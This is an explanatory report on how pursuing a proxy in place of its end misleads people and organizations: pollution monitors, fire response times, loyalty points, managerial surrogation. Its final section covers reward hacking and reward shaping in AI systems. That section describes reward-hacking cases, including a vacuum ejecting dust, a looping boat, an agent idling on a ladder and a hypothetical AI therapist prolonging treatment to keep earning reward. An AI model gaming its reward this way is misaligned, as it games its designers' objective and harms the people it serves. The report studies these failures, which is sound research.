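A utility function for a proxy also goes out of date. Baecher argued that preferences over "basic" attributes, which measure ends, change less over time than preferences over proxies and depend less on how much a person knows about the subject. He gave the example of limits on radiation exposure, which governments changed as scientists learned more about radiation's effects on health. He doubted that people's feelings about illness and death had changed nearly as much.

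The uncertain pollutant shows the same effect. The agency's disutility for 10 tonnes is 34 while the rate is unknown. If research establishes that the rate is 0.8, the disutility rises to 64, and if the rate is 0.2, it drops to 4. In both cases the agency dislikes illness exactly as much as before. If it had recorded only its preferences over tonnes, it would have to interview its officials again, whereas with preferences over illness an analyst could simply change the rate.

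Changes in exposure limits are imperfect evidence for Baecher's claim. A government may also tighten a limit because shielding has become cheaper, or because voters have become less willing to accept risks that others impose on them, which would be a change in preferences about ends. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that preferences over a proxy change whenever preferences over the end change or beliefs about the link between the two change.

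Baecher recommended that analysts assess utilities for illness and death and use probabilities to connect them to exposure. He allowed an exception when this is impossible, or when the decision maker already has a feeling for what a given exposure means. A deputy fire chief may well have such a feeling for response times, after years of seeing what happens when trucks arrive late. But that feeling is based on past fires, so if newer furniture burns faster, his answers will understate the value of saving a minute until he has seen enough new fires.

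### When an action moves only the proxy

The formula for the utility of a proxy has a condition hidden in it. It uses P(x | y), the probability of each level of the end given the level of the proxy, and so assumes that it doesn't matter how the proxy got there. If a is the action that the decision maker takes, the condition is

P(x | y, a) = P(x | y) for every action a under consideration

In the clean-air programmes, tonnes of emissions cut were a poor proxy for illnesses prevented, because a tonne cut from the buses prevented 15 times as many illnesses as a tonne cut from the power station. An analyst who estimates the relation between a proxy and its end from past records can make a worse mistake, because the records may contain no example of the action being considered.

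Suppose a city has one pollution monitor, at a busy junction. For years its readings have tracked the pollution people breathe across the city, and each part per million on the monitor has corresponded to 20 illnesses a year. The reading is now 10 ppm, and the mayor promises to lower it to 6. Her staff can do this in three ways.

| Action | Reading (ppm) | Illnesses predicted from past readings | Actual illnesses |
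|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Reduce traffic throughout the city | 6 | 120 | 120 |
| Divert traffic from the junction to streets just as crowded with people | 6 | 120 | 200 |
| Move the monitor to a park | 6 | 120 | 200 |

The old relation between readings and illnesses held because pollution affected both the monitor and people's lungs. Reducing traffic lowers pollution, so readings and illnesses both fall. Moving the monitor changes the reading without changing the air, although the new reading of 6 ppm is a correct measurement of the air in the park.

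A proxy that causes harm differs from one that only indicates it, though the two look alike in an agency's records. Emissions cause illness, so an agency that reduces them may prevent some. A pollution monitor's reading is only a sign of the pollution, and lowering it without reducing the pollution achieves nothing. In Keeney's terms, only lower emissions are a means to better health.

This general point is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This can happen even if the mayor's staff are honest. If moving the monitor is cheaper than reducing traffic and the value model scores only the reading, the model ranks the move first. Reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted,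 has a similar structure.

Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the proxy. Thomson mapped more than 21,000 structural fires in New York between 2002 and 2010 and found that the districts with the shortest response times also had the heaviest losses. Thomson's explanation is that as the department grew, it put its companies where fires were most common, so frequent fires led to both more losses and more engines. An analyst who took the correlation at face value would wrongly conclude that fast fire engines cause deaths.

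The city used response times to decide which fire companies to close. It shut six in 2003, and in 2011 the department listed another 20. Most were in areas with short response times, where a closure appeared to do the least harm. According to Thomson, 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. An extra minute of response time matters more in a district with many fires, because it applies to more of them. Thomson's maps show where the companies were, but not how many deaths the closures caused. To estimate that, an analyst would have to compare districts that lost a company with similar districts that kept theirs.

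### When a proxy is good enough

Despite these problems, measuring the end can be worse than measuring a proxy. Deaths in fires are rare, so a single district's count is weak evidence of how well one year's policy worked. If a district averages four deaths a year, chance alone will put the count at two or fewer, or at six or more, in nearly half of all years. A new engine that prevents one death a year would be very hard to detect in these counts, but its effect would show up quickly in the response times of a thousand alarms.

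A proxy also works well when the decision does not depend on exactly how strongly the proxy is linked to the end. Suppose a filter would cut emissions of the uncertain pollutant from 10 tonnes to 6. This would reduce disutility by 0.04 × (100 − 36) = 2.56 points if the low rate is correct, and by 0.64 × (100 − 36) = 40.96 points if the high rate is correct. The filter is worth buying at either rate if it costs the equivalent of 2 points, and at neither if it costs 50. In both cases, the officials can decide on tonnes and dollars alone, without agreeing on which rate is correct.

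Between those limits, the decision depends on the expected reduction in disutility, which is 0.34 × 64 = 21.76 points. At a cost of 18 points the filter is worth buying, but an analyst who used the average rate would value the reduction at only 16 points and reject the filter. The calculation applies only to a filter that removes the pollutant. If the device only blows the smoke away from the instrument that measures it, the reduction in disutility is zero at either rate.

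## What happens when people pursue a means as if it were the end

People can lose sight of an end without building a value model. They adopt a goal such as meeting a limit or collecting points because it serves something they want, and then pursue it for its own sake. Keeney's advice to start from values implies that they may overlook other ways to reach the end, neglect how the means affects their other ends, and keep pursuing the means after it has stopped helping.

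### A limit on sulphur dioxide

In the MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney gives the example of people who compare air pollution standards in parts per million rather than by their effects on health, visibility and jobs. This example illustrates the warnings about alternatives and side effects. The warning about carrying on too long follows from the definition of a means, which has no value once it no longer serves an end.

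Suppose a city must choose a limit for sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and adds to haze. The figures are invented.

| Option | Concentration (ppm) | Illnesses a year | Hazy days a year | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new limit | 0.10 | 500 | 60 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.08 | 0.08 | 300 | 40 | 50 |
| Limit of 0.06 | 0.06 | 200 | 30 | 150 |
| Limit of 0.04 | 0.04 | 190 | 29 | 600 |
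| Limit of 0.08, with air filters for schools and asthma patients | 0.08 | 180 | 40 | 50 |

Officials who judge options by ppm would probably never propose the filters, because filters don't change the outdoor air. Yet the filters prevent another 120 illnesses, and together with the 0.08 limit they protect health better than the strictest limit does. Measuring the air more carefully would not correct this mistake, because the filters would still be missing from the officials' list of options.

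Tightening the limit from 0.08 to 0.06 prevents 100 illnesses and 10 hazy days but eliminates 100 jobs. Reasonable people could accept or reject that trade-off, but officials who look only at the concentration would tighten the limit without considering it.

The next step, from 0.06 to 0.04 ppm, prevents only 10 illnesses, compared with 200 for the first cut of 0.02 ppm. It also prevents one hazy day and eliminates another 450 jobs. Officials who count every 0.02 ppm as equal progress have no reason to stop cutting.

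A person can heed some of these warnings and not others. If the officials had listed health, visibility and jobs but compared only limits, they would have noticed the lost jobs and the shrinking benefits, but they would still have missed the filters.

An official can pursue a low reading, however, without mistaking it for an end. Her superiors may promote people who meet the limit, in which case a low reading serves her own ends. Or she may treat the reading as evidence about people's health, which it often is. To show that people mistake a means for an end, an experimenter has to rule out both explanations.

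### Working for points

Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, studied what they call a *medium*, a token such as points that people earn through effort and can trade for something they want. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they offered one group of students a choice between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. A second group could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven, and could trade 60 points for the vanilla or 100 for the pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task.

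The longer task looks much better in points per minute (14.3 against 10) but is worse in gallons of ice cream per minute (0.14 against 0.17). The experiment resembles the test for a means objective because Hsee and colleagues introduced points without changing the work or the ice cream. Students who cared about points only as a way to get ice cream should have chosen as the first group did.

Ordinary incentives cannot explain the difference, because both groups were offered the same rewards for the same work. Some students may have inferred that the pistachio ice cream was better because it required more points. They would then have been mistaken about the ice cream, rather than valuing points for their own sake. It seems unlikely that many students relied on points to judge two familiar flavours, but the comparison between the groups doesn't rule this out.

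Hsee and colleagues describe two further effects of a medium. It can make an uncertain reward look certain. For example, an hour's work may be sure to earn ten tickets, but the tickets only enter the holder in a prize draw. A medium can also make diminishing returns look steady. If each hour of work earns 10 points, and the first 10 points buy a $20 meal, the next 10 a $5 dessert and the next 10 a $1 coffee, someone who counts points will think the third hour is as productive as the first. This second effect is relevant to the warning about carrying on too long, because the officials who tightened the limit from 0.06 to 0.04 ppm made the same error.

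Ten years later, Hsieh (2013) wrote in *Means versus Ends* that it was still unclear how robust the effect was, and tested a similar choice. She asked 69 people from an online panel to imagine putting $5,000 into a savings certificate. A bank branch five minutes away offered a $100 bonus immediately, and a branch six minutes away offered $150 after three years. In a pretest with 74 people, 86% preferred the immediate $100. In the main experiment, some participants saw the same offers with points attached, 100 points now for the nearer branch or 150 points now for the farther one.

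Before choosing, each participant read an invented article that portrayed markets as either fixed or changeable. The points had more influence on people who had read that markets can change. Hsieh's explanation is that people who believe in change attend more to the process of reaching a goal, and less to the outcome, than people who believe in fixed traits. In a later experiment, she used advertising to draw the attention of people who believe in change to the final reward, but the points still influenced them. This suggests that reminding people of the end may not stop them from pursuing the means.

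The 69 people were spread over four conditions, with only about 17 in each, so the difference between the two kinds of reader could easily be due to chance. The option that Hsieh treats as inferior is also quite attractive to a patient saver, since waiting three years for $150 instead of taking $100 amounts to a return of about 14.5% a year. Still, the points did not make the $150 arrive any sooner, so they gave nobody a new reason to wait.

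Van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda (2004), in *Irrelevant Information and Mediated Intertemporal Choice*, found that loyalty points influenced even consumers who knew the prices and could easily see that the points were irrelevant. In one comparison, which Hsieh describes, two airlines required the same purchases for the same reward and gave the same total points, but on different schedules. Most people chose the airline that gave more points for the first purchase.

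Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether someone has mistaken a means for an end. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Love Reward Points* estimates that a traveller has to spend about $2,000 on Delta tickets to earn a flight worth roughly $120. At that rate, a traveller who pays $50 more for a ticket to collect 250 extra miles gets back about $3. But a consultant who keeps the miles while her client pays for the ticket gains the $3 and loses nothing, so she may book the more expensive flight even though she understands what the miles are worth.

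### Managers and their measures

Accounting researchers have studied a similar mistake inside firms, which they call *surrogation*. A firm usually expresses its strategy as a set of performance measures, and managers may then lose sight of the strategy and act as though the measures were what the firm wanted. For example, a hotel chain that wants guests to come back may use a survey score to track how well its hotels are doing. A manager who surrogates treats a higher score as success in itself.

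*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which managers were less inclined to mistake a measure for the strategic aim behind it when their pay depended on several measures of that aim than when it depended on one. This comparison alone doesn't show whether managers confuse the measure with the aim or pursue it out of self-interest. Suppose the hotel manager can fund only one of two projects. Repairing the rooms raises the survey score by 2 points and brings back 50 guests, while urging happy guests to fill in the survey raises it by 6 points and brings back nobody.

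| | Repair the rooms | Promote the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at $500 a point | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Bonus at $250 a point and $30 a returning guest | $2,000 | $1,500 |

A manager who wants only her bonus would promote the survey under the first scheme and repair the rooms under the second. She would appear to surrogate less under the second scheme, which adds another measure, even though she understood the strategy equally well under both. To detect whether a manager has confused the measure with the strategy, an experimenter needs a decision or judgement that doesn't affect her pay.

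*Surrogation*, a study of measurement and cognitive effort, reports an experiment in which the mere presence of a measure led managers to treat it as if it were the strategy, even when their pay didn't depend on it. The study found support for the explanation that thinking about the measure takes less mental effort than keeping the strategy in mind. Earlier research had found that performance pay makes this substitution, called surrogation, worse, so a manager's pay and her habits of thought may both lead her to focus on the measure.

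Brain scans provide some indirect evidence that measures are easier to think about than strategy. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that brain regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. A survey score is apparently easier to picture than guests' loyalty. But the scans do not show that people who find the score easier to picture will also choose it over loyalty.

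Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers are less prone to treat a performance measure as if it were the strategy when they have helped select that strategy. Self-interest alone doesn't readily explain this, because helping to choose a strategy doesn't necessarily change what a manager earns from a high score. Managers may remember the strategy better after weighing it against others, or feel more committed to it.

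Pressure to reach a target can also lead people astray without confusing them. *When Performance Goals Backfire* (Government Executive, 2019) describes a separate experiment in which David Welsh of Arizona State University and his colleagues gave some people a goal for their results and others a goal for what they should learn. Of those with a results goal, 61% inflated their results, compared with 44% of those with a learning goal. People who inflate a result presumably know that the true one is lower. The article also reports advice against tying pay to a numerical target. Following that advice should reduce the temptation to cheat, but it will not fully cure surrogation if a measure can distract managers even when their pay doesn't depend on it.

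### Judging the result by the effort

A person who regularly checks whether her means is working may still not notice when it stops, as four studies in *The input bias* (Chinander and Schweitzer, 2003) suggest. Chinander and Schweitzer told people how much had gone into making something and asked them to judge how good it was.

| What people judged | Participants | Input they heard about | Average rating when the input was high | Average rating when it was low |
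|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded talk on electronic ink | 83 | Preparation time | 7.11 | 5.86 |
| Recorded talk on optical switches | The same 83 | Preparation time | 7.38 | 6.62 |
| Chocolate fudge | 60 | Cost of machinery | 5.00 | 3.43 |
| Electronic ink talk, with the time revealed afterwards | 63 | Preparation time | 7.65 | 6.21 |
| Sweetened iced tea | 80 | Cost of machinery | 4.60 | 3.48 |
| Iced tea with salt and lime juice | 80 | Cost of machinery | 4.28 | 4.68 |

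Participants rated the talks from 1 to 10. For the fudge and the tea, they compared two samples on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table shows how strongly they favoured the second. The "long" preparation time was 8 hours 34 minutes and the "short" one was 37 minutes. In every row except the last, people gave significantly better ratings when they believed more had gone into the product.

Nobody earned anything by praising a talk or a piece of fudge, so incentives don't explain these results. Inference may explain some of them. Raters judged the speaker's knowledge as well as the talk, and they could reasonably suppose that someone who prepared for a whole day knows more. But 77% of the raters in the first study said that preparation time should not influence them. Those people still rated the electronic ink talk 7.23 after hearing of a long preparation and 5.77 after hearing of a short one.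 For the other talk, their ratings differed less, and the difference could have been due to chance.

Chinander and Schweitzer also checked whether knowing the preparation time made people watch a talk more favourably. When they revealed the time only after the talk had ended, the bias remained. They think people automatically associate more input with better output because the two often go together.

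These studies suggest how someone could fail to notice that a means has stopped working. For example, city officials who know how much industry has spent on cleaner air might think the public is healthier than it is, and go on to cut pollution from 0.06 to 0.04 ppm. The studies don't show that anyone comes to value effort for its own sake, because the participants were judging results and had no reason to pursue preparation time or expensive machinery.

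Other people can exploit the bias. Chinander and Schweitzer mention a Japanese company that built custom bicycles in less than three hours but delivered them three weeks after the order. They conjecture that the wait made customers think more highly of their bicycles.

The result for the salty tea is more encouraging, since information about the machinery made no detectable difference to people's opinion of the tea. Chinander and Schweitzer think that a very bad result prompts people to reason more carefully. Alternatively, when neither tea is fit to drink, people may see little quality to credit to a machine. Under either explanation, people would be slowest to notice that a means was failing when its results were still tolerable.

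Chinander and Schweitzer recommend that managers have people judge important results without knowing what went into them. A hospital could ask outside doctors to assess patients' recovery without telling them which treatment cost more. Asking reviewers to justify their ratings might lead them to rely more on inputs such as hours worked, which look objective and are easy to cite.

### Why organizations pursue means anyway

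Few people in an organization would know what to do each day if they all worked directly towards its ends. The political scientist Herbert Simon described the usual solution in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). An organization divides its end into means and assigns each one to a subordinate, who treats it as her own end, divides it again and passes the parts on. Each objective in the chain is therefore a means for the person who assigns it and an end for the person who receives it.

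A fire department exists to limit deaths and damage. Its chief can pursue this by preventing fires and by putting them out, and can give each task to a separate division. The head of firefighting turns her task into staffing stations and keeping engines ready, and one firefighter's job becomes checking hoses at eight o'clock. He couldn't work out from an instruction to minimize deaths which hoses to check. He can also see within minutes whether he has checked them, while the number of deaths depends on housing, weather and many other things he doesn't control.

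Dividing the work this way also helps people coordinate. If two crews each judged for themselves how best to save lives, both might drive to the larger of two fires and leave the smaller one to spread. Fixed districts prevent that, though a crew will occasionally stay in its district when it could have done more good elsewhere.

Simon noted that the connection between an organization's daily activities and its ultimate objectives is often obscure, and that the objectives themselves may be vague or in conflict. He also thought that means and ends can't be separated entirely, since people often care about the means they use. A fire department, for example, would have reasons not to search homes without permission even if the searches prevented fires.

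### Using means to find new alternatives

The experiments on points and effort gave people their options, so they cannot show whether someone who pursues a means overlooks better options. They also do not test Keeney's claim that means objectives help people think of alternatives. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) turns that claim into a computer procedure.

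Engineers who plan energy systems often use a model to find the cheapest system that meets demand. To see what else is possible, they can allow the cost to rise a little and ask for systems that differ from the cheapest one:

minimize Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × f*

Here f(x) is the cost of a system, f* is the lowest possible cost, and ε is the extra share of cost the engineers will accept. Each xᵢ is the amount of something in the system, such as the capacity of its heat pumps, and the weights wᵢ determine what the model minimizes or maximizes. Engineers usually group these amounts by technology or region. The resulting systems differ technically, but the differences may not matter to anyone.

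Bergup and colleagues group technologies according to people's objectives. For each attribute, they identify the technologies that raise it most and those that raise it least, then have the model increase or decrease each group as far as the budget allows. One objective in their case study is to limit disruption on a university campus, and its attribute is the number of truck deliveries a year.

A small example with invented costs shows how this works. A campus needs 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of heat a year. Wood-fired boilers supply it for €80,000 per GWh but need trucks to bring the wood, and heat pumps supply it for €100,000 per GWh with no deliveries. The cheapest system uses only wood and costs €8 million. If the university accepts a cost 10% higher, it has €8.8 million to spend. Minimizing heat from wood within that budget gives 60 GWh from wood and 40 GWh from heat pumps:

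60 × €80,000 + 40 × €100,000 = €8.8 million

Deliveries fall by 40%, and the university has an alternative that the search for the lowest cost would have missed. For this step, the model treats "use less wood" as if it were an end. This is harmless because the university will later score the system on cost, disruption and its other objectives, and give it no credit for avoiding wood.

Bergup and colleagues applied the procedure to Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which used 209 GWh of energy in 2019 and plans to eliminate its greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including energy managers, student representatives and a member of a climate group, and derived 11 attributes from the interviews. The model generated 691 alternatives, which the researchers ranked using the preferences of 11 stakeholders.

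Bergup and colleagues acknowledge that, within a group of technologies, the model changes whichever is cheapest to change, which may not be the one that affects people's objectives most. Keeney's criticism also applies to the list of objectives, which includes both a diverse energy supply and low exposure to price fluctuations. Diversity presumably matters in part because it reduces that exposure, so the ranking may count the same benefit twice for some systems. To test whether interviews improve the search, researchers could generate another 691 alternatives from ordinary groups of technologies and see which set contains the systems that stakeholders like best.

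### When it is safe to delegate a means

Chinander and Schweitzer consider inputs a fair substitute for outcomes when the relationship between the two is direct, consistent and unbiased. Their examples show how each condition can fail. A longer hospital stay may harm a patient because it raises the risk of infection. Some people achieve more than others in the same number of hours. An employee may stay late only to make her manager think she is working hard.

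The same conditions apply when a superior gives a subordinate a means to pursue, but the relationship between the means and the end must also hold for everything the subordinate might do. The director of the clean-air agency, whose programme for the city's buses avoids 6 illnesses for each tonne of emissions it cuts, could reasonably ask the bus depot manager to reduce emissions. The manager knows far more about engines than the director, and as long as she works on buses in the crowded centre, the tonnes she cuts are a fair guide to the illnesses avoided. They would be a poor guide if she could also claim credit for cutting emissions from equipment outside the city, or for moving the instrument that records emissions, a danger that Goodhart's law describes.

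The director also has to limit the side effects. The manager could cut emissions quickly by cancelling the night buses, but that would strand hospital cleaners and bar staff. If the manager has to keep to the timetable, she can't cancel the buses, and she doesn't have to weigh the interests of passengers against those of people with asthma.

A price often works better than a target because the manager can use it to decide when to stop. The agency would pay up to $100,000 to avoid an illness, and cutting a tonne of bus emissions avoids six, so each tonne cut is worth $600,000 to it. Suppose the manager can cut 6 tonnes for $150,000 each, another 4 for $275,000 each and a final 2 for $900,000 each. If the director sets a target of 12 tonnes, the manager will pay for all of them, and the last two will cost $150,000 for each illness they avoid. If the director instead tells her to make every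 cut that costs less than $600,000 a tonne, she will stop at 10.

The price will be wrong if people move out of the centre or doctors find a better treatment, so the director has to review it. She must also keep looking for ways to protect health that don't involve buses, because nobody at the depot has a reason to propose air filters for schools.

Telling the manager what the tonnes are for would help, and involving her in choosing the strategy would help more. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, managers who were involved in that choice were less prone to surrogation. The manager may be the first to notice that buses on one route now run almost empty past offices that have closed. If she knows that the agency wants fewer people to fall ill, she can tell the director that cleaner buses there will no longer do much good.

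## AI systems given a proxy as their objective

The bus depot manager knew what the cuts were for, so she could report that cleaner buses on an empty route had stopped doing much good. A system that learns by trial and error gets only the score from its reward function, without the designer's reasons for rewarding something, so training can't take those reasons into account.

Designers often have practical reasons to reward a means. If the end is rare or distant, a system that starts out acting at random will hardly ever reach it, so rewarding steps along the way helps the system learn faster. The end may also be hard to express. The formal model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that designers' true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the system optimizes a proxy instead.

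A system that infers the reward from people's choices can also mistake a means for an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, it should cook vegetables more often, but if she chose them for her health, she may dislike them, and a healthier ice cream would suit her better. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare two short stretches of behaviour only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps while looking ahead, with enough data the method gives each state a reward equal to the value of everything they expect from it, plus a constant. The method therefore rewards useful means as if they were ends.

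*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing what the designers wanted. A vacuum cleaner ejects dust so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game loops in place to gather points instead of winning. The paper distinguishes this from a *negative side effect*, which happens when the designer leaves out something she cares about. King Midas made that mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food.

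In Keeney's terms, the vacuum cleaner's designer rewarded a means, collecting dust, instead of the end, a clean floor, whereas Midas had an incomplete set of fundamental objectives. This link to Keeney is this report's interpretation of the AI research. Neither Marklund and colleagues' paper nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* cites him, and Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* doesn't mention him.

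### Paying a bicycle to approach its goal

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to guide a system while it learns. It is the closest formal parallel to double counting, because the designer gives credit for a means in addition to the end it serves.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a target location. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and could then ride away without a penalty.

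Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on their paper illustrate the problem with a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions costs 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still costs 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back.

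The remedy is to give each position a number, called its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the agent's reward for each move. If the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back brings an additional penalty of 3. The goal also has a potential of 9, so the last move earns no bonus.

| Route from the first position | Points without a bonus | With 3 points per move forward | With the change in potential |
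|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Forward and back 1,000 times, then to the goal | −1,903 | 1,106 | −1,894 |

The agent always does better by delaying its arrival under the simple bonus. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, every route to the goal earns exactly 9 points more than it would without a bonus, so going straight there is still best.

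The theorem also covers agents that discount later rewards, counting a reward t steps away at γᵗ times its size, where γ is at most 1. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps from a starting state s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

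Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks towards zero as the agent continues, and the total bonus approaches −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change. If γ is 1, the theorem assumes that the agent always ends up in the same final state, so the last potential is the same for every route. Either way, the bonus adds the same amount to every *policy* (a rule for what to do in each state), so the ranking of policies does not change, and those that were nearly the best remain so.

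Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the original rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a simple bonus for moving forward would be harmless if the bicycle could never turn back.

Keeney's rule gives a means no weight in a value model, but the theorem allows credit for a means if the total credit is the same whatever the agent does. The clean-air agency's 0.2 points per tonne did not meet this condition because the programmes cut different amounts. The agency's error was limited by the tonnes each programme could cut, while the bicycle-riding agent could collect its bonus indefinitely.

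A bonus that cannot affect the final ranking is still useful, because a learning system has to find its alternatives by trying them. Keeney uses means objectives to think of alternatives and fundamental objectives to compare them. A reward function does both with one number, and basing the bonus on a potential helps guide the search without distorting the comparison. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a final square. If the estimated length of the trip was 40 steps, the potential rose by 8 points with each flag. The agent received credit for each means as it achieved it, and the best route stayed the same.

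Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. The potential therefore works like an initial guess about which states are promising, rather than a preference for those states. A bad guess can slow learning without changing the learner's objective.

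The theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with. If that reward is a poor proxy, such as the reading on the mayor's pollution monitor, shaping will help the system learn sooner how to lower the reading.

### How small a credit can do harm

Marklund and colleagues show that even a small reward for a means can divert an agent. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state where it earns nothing. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, which loses it 1 point, and then a goal worth M points, after which it returns to the ordinary state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

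Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, gives it a reward of 5 points. An agent that completes the cycle earns 105 points in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, but one that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy for the flawed reward is to stay there forever, which loses 1 point per step under the true reward, the worst result possible. Any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state has this effect, even though the goal is worth a hundred times as much.

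Klassen notes that an ideal potential for a state would be the total future reward the agent can expect from it. Marklund and colleagues find that using the same quantity as the reward is disastrous. With a potential, the agent is rewarded for a change in its prospects, so it gets no bonus for waiting in a promising state. If the reward equals those prospects, the agent collects it again at every step, even while waiting.

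The problem arises in environments where the agent can rarely reach the goal but can easily remain in, or return to, a state that is useful only as a way to the goal. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent, which learned its reward from human feedback, had to use a ladder to get a key but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

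Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. An AI that learned its reward from therapists' choices might receive reward for each short period of resistance. It might then keep assigning one-minute exercises, because curing the patient would end both the treatment and the reward.

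The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more general, but acknowledge that their exact definition of confusing means with ends is probably too narrow for real systems.

### Leaving ends out

A designer who rewards only genuine ends can also do harm by omitting some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world. Because resources are limited, more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

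Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point.

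| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves both the proxy and true utility. Reducing diversity from 7 to 6 frees 49 − 36 = 13 units of resources, enough to raise revenue from 1 to 3.7. Later, reducing diversity by the same amount raises revenue much less. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) treats optimization as a search that produces one candidate policy after another. Designers who tracked only the proxy during such a search would see improvement at every stage in the table, although true utility peaks at the second stage.

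Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with those it includes. It gives conditions under which optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, the second condition means that if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing benefits and rising costs can make this condition hold. In the table, the harm stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. Harm could be unlimited only if lowering the omitted attribute kept freeing resources.

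Harm is not guaranteed if people can trade the attributes at a constant rate. Suppose utility is revenue plus diversity, and the two together cannot exceed 10. A robot that gives up one unit of diversity for each unit of revenue then leaves utility at 10, however far it goes. This utility function is unlikely to describe what anybody wants from a website, but it shows that omitting an attribute from the robot's objective is not enough by itself to cause harm.

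Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having the robot keep every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy correctly values the remaining attributes, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But there may be no gains to make. In the example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units at the start, and revenue and engagement already divide the other 2 in the best way, so the robot could not improve anything. It would also have to protect attributes that nobody had told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

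Alternatively, the person could revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can respond. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. She can do better if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never sacrifices more than it needs to for a given gain. She should then reward the attributes that currently add most utility for the resources they use. In the example, she should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop the robot. The method works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up.

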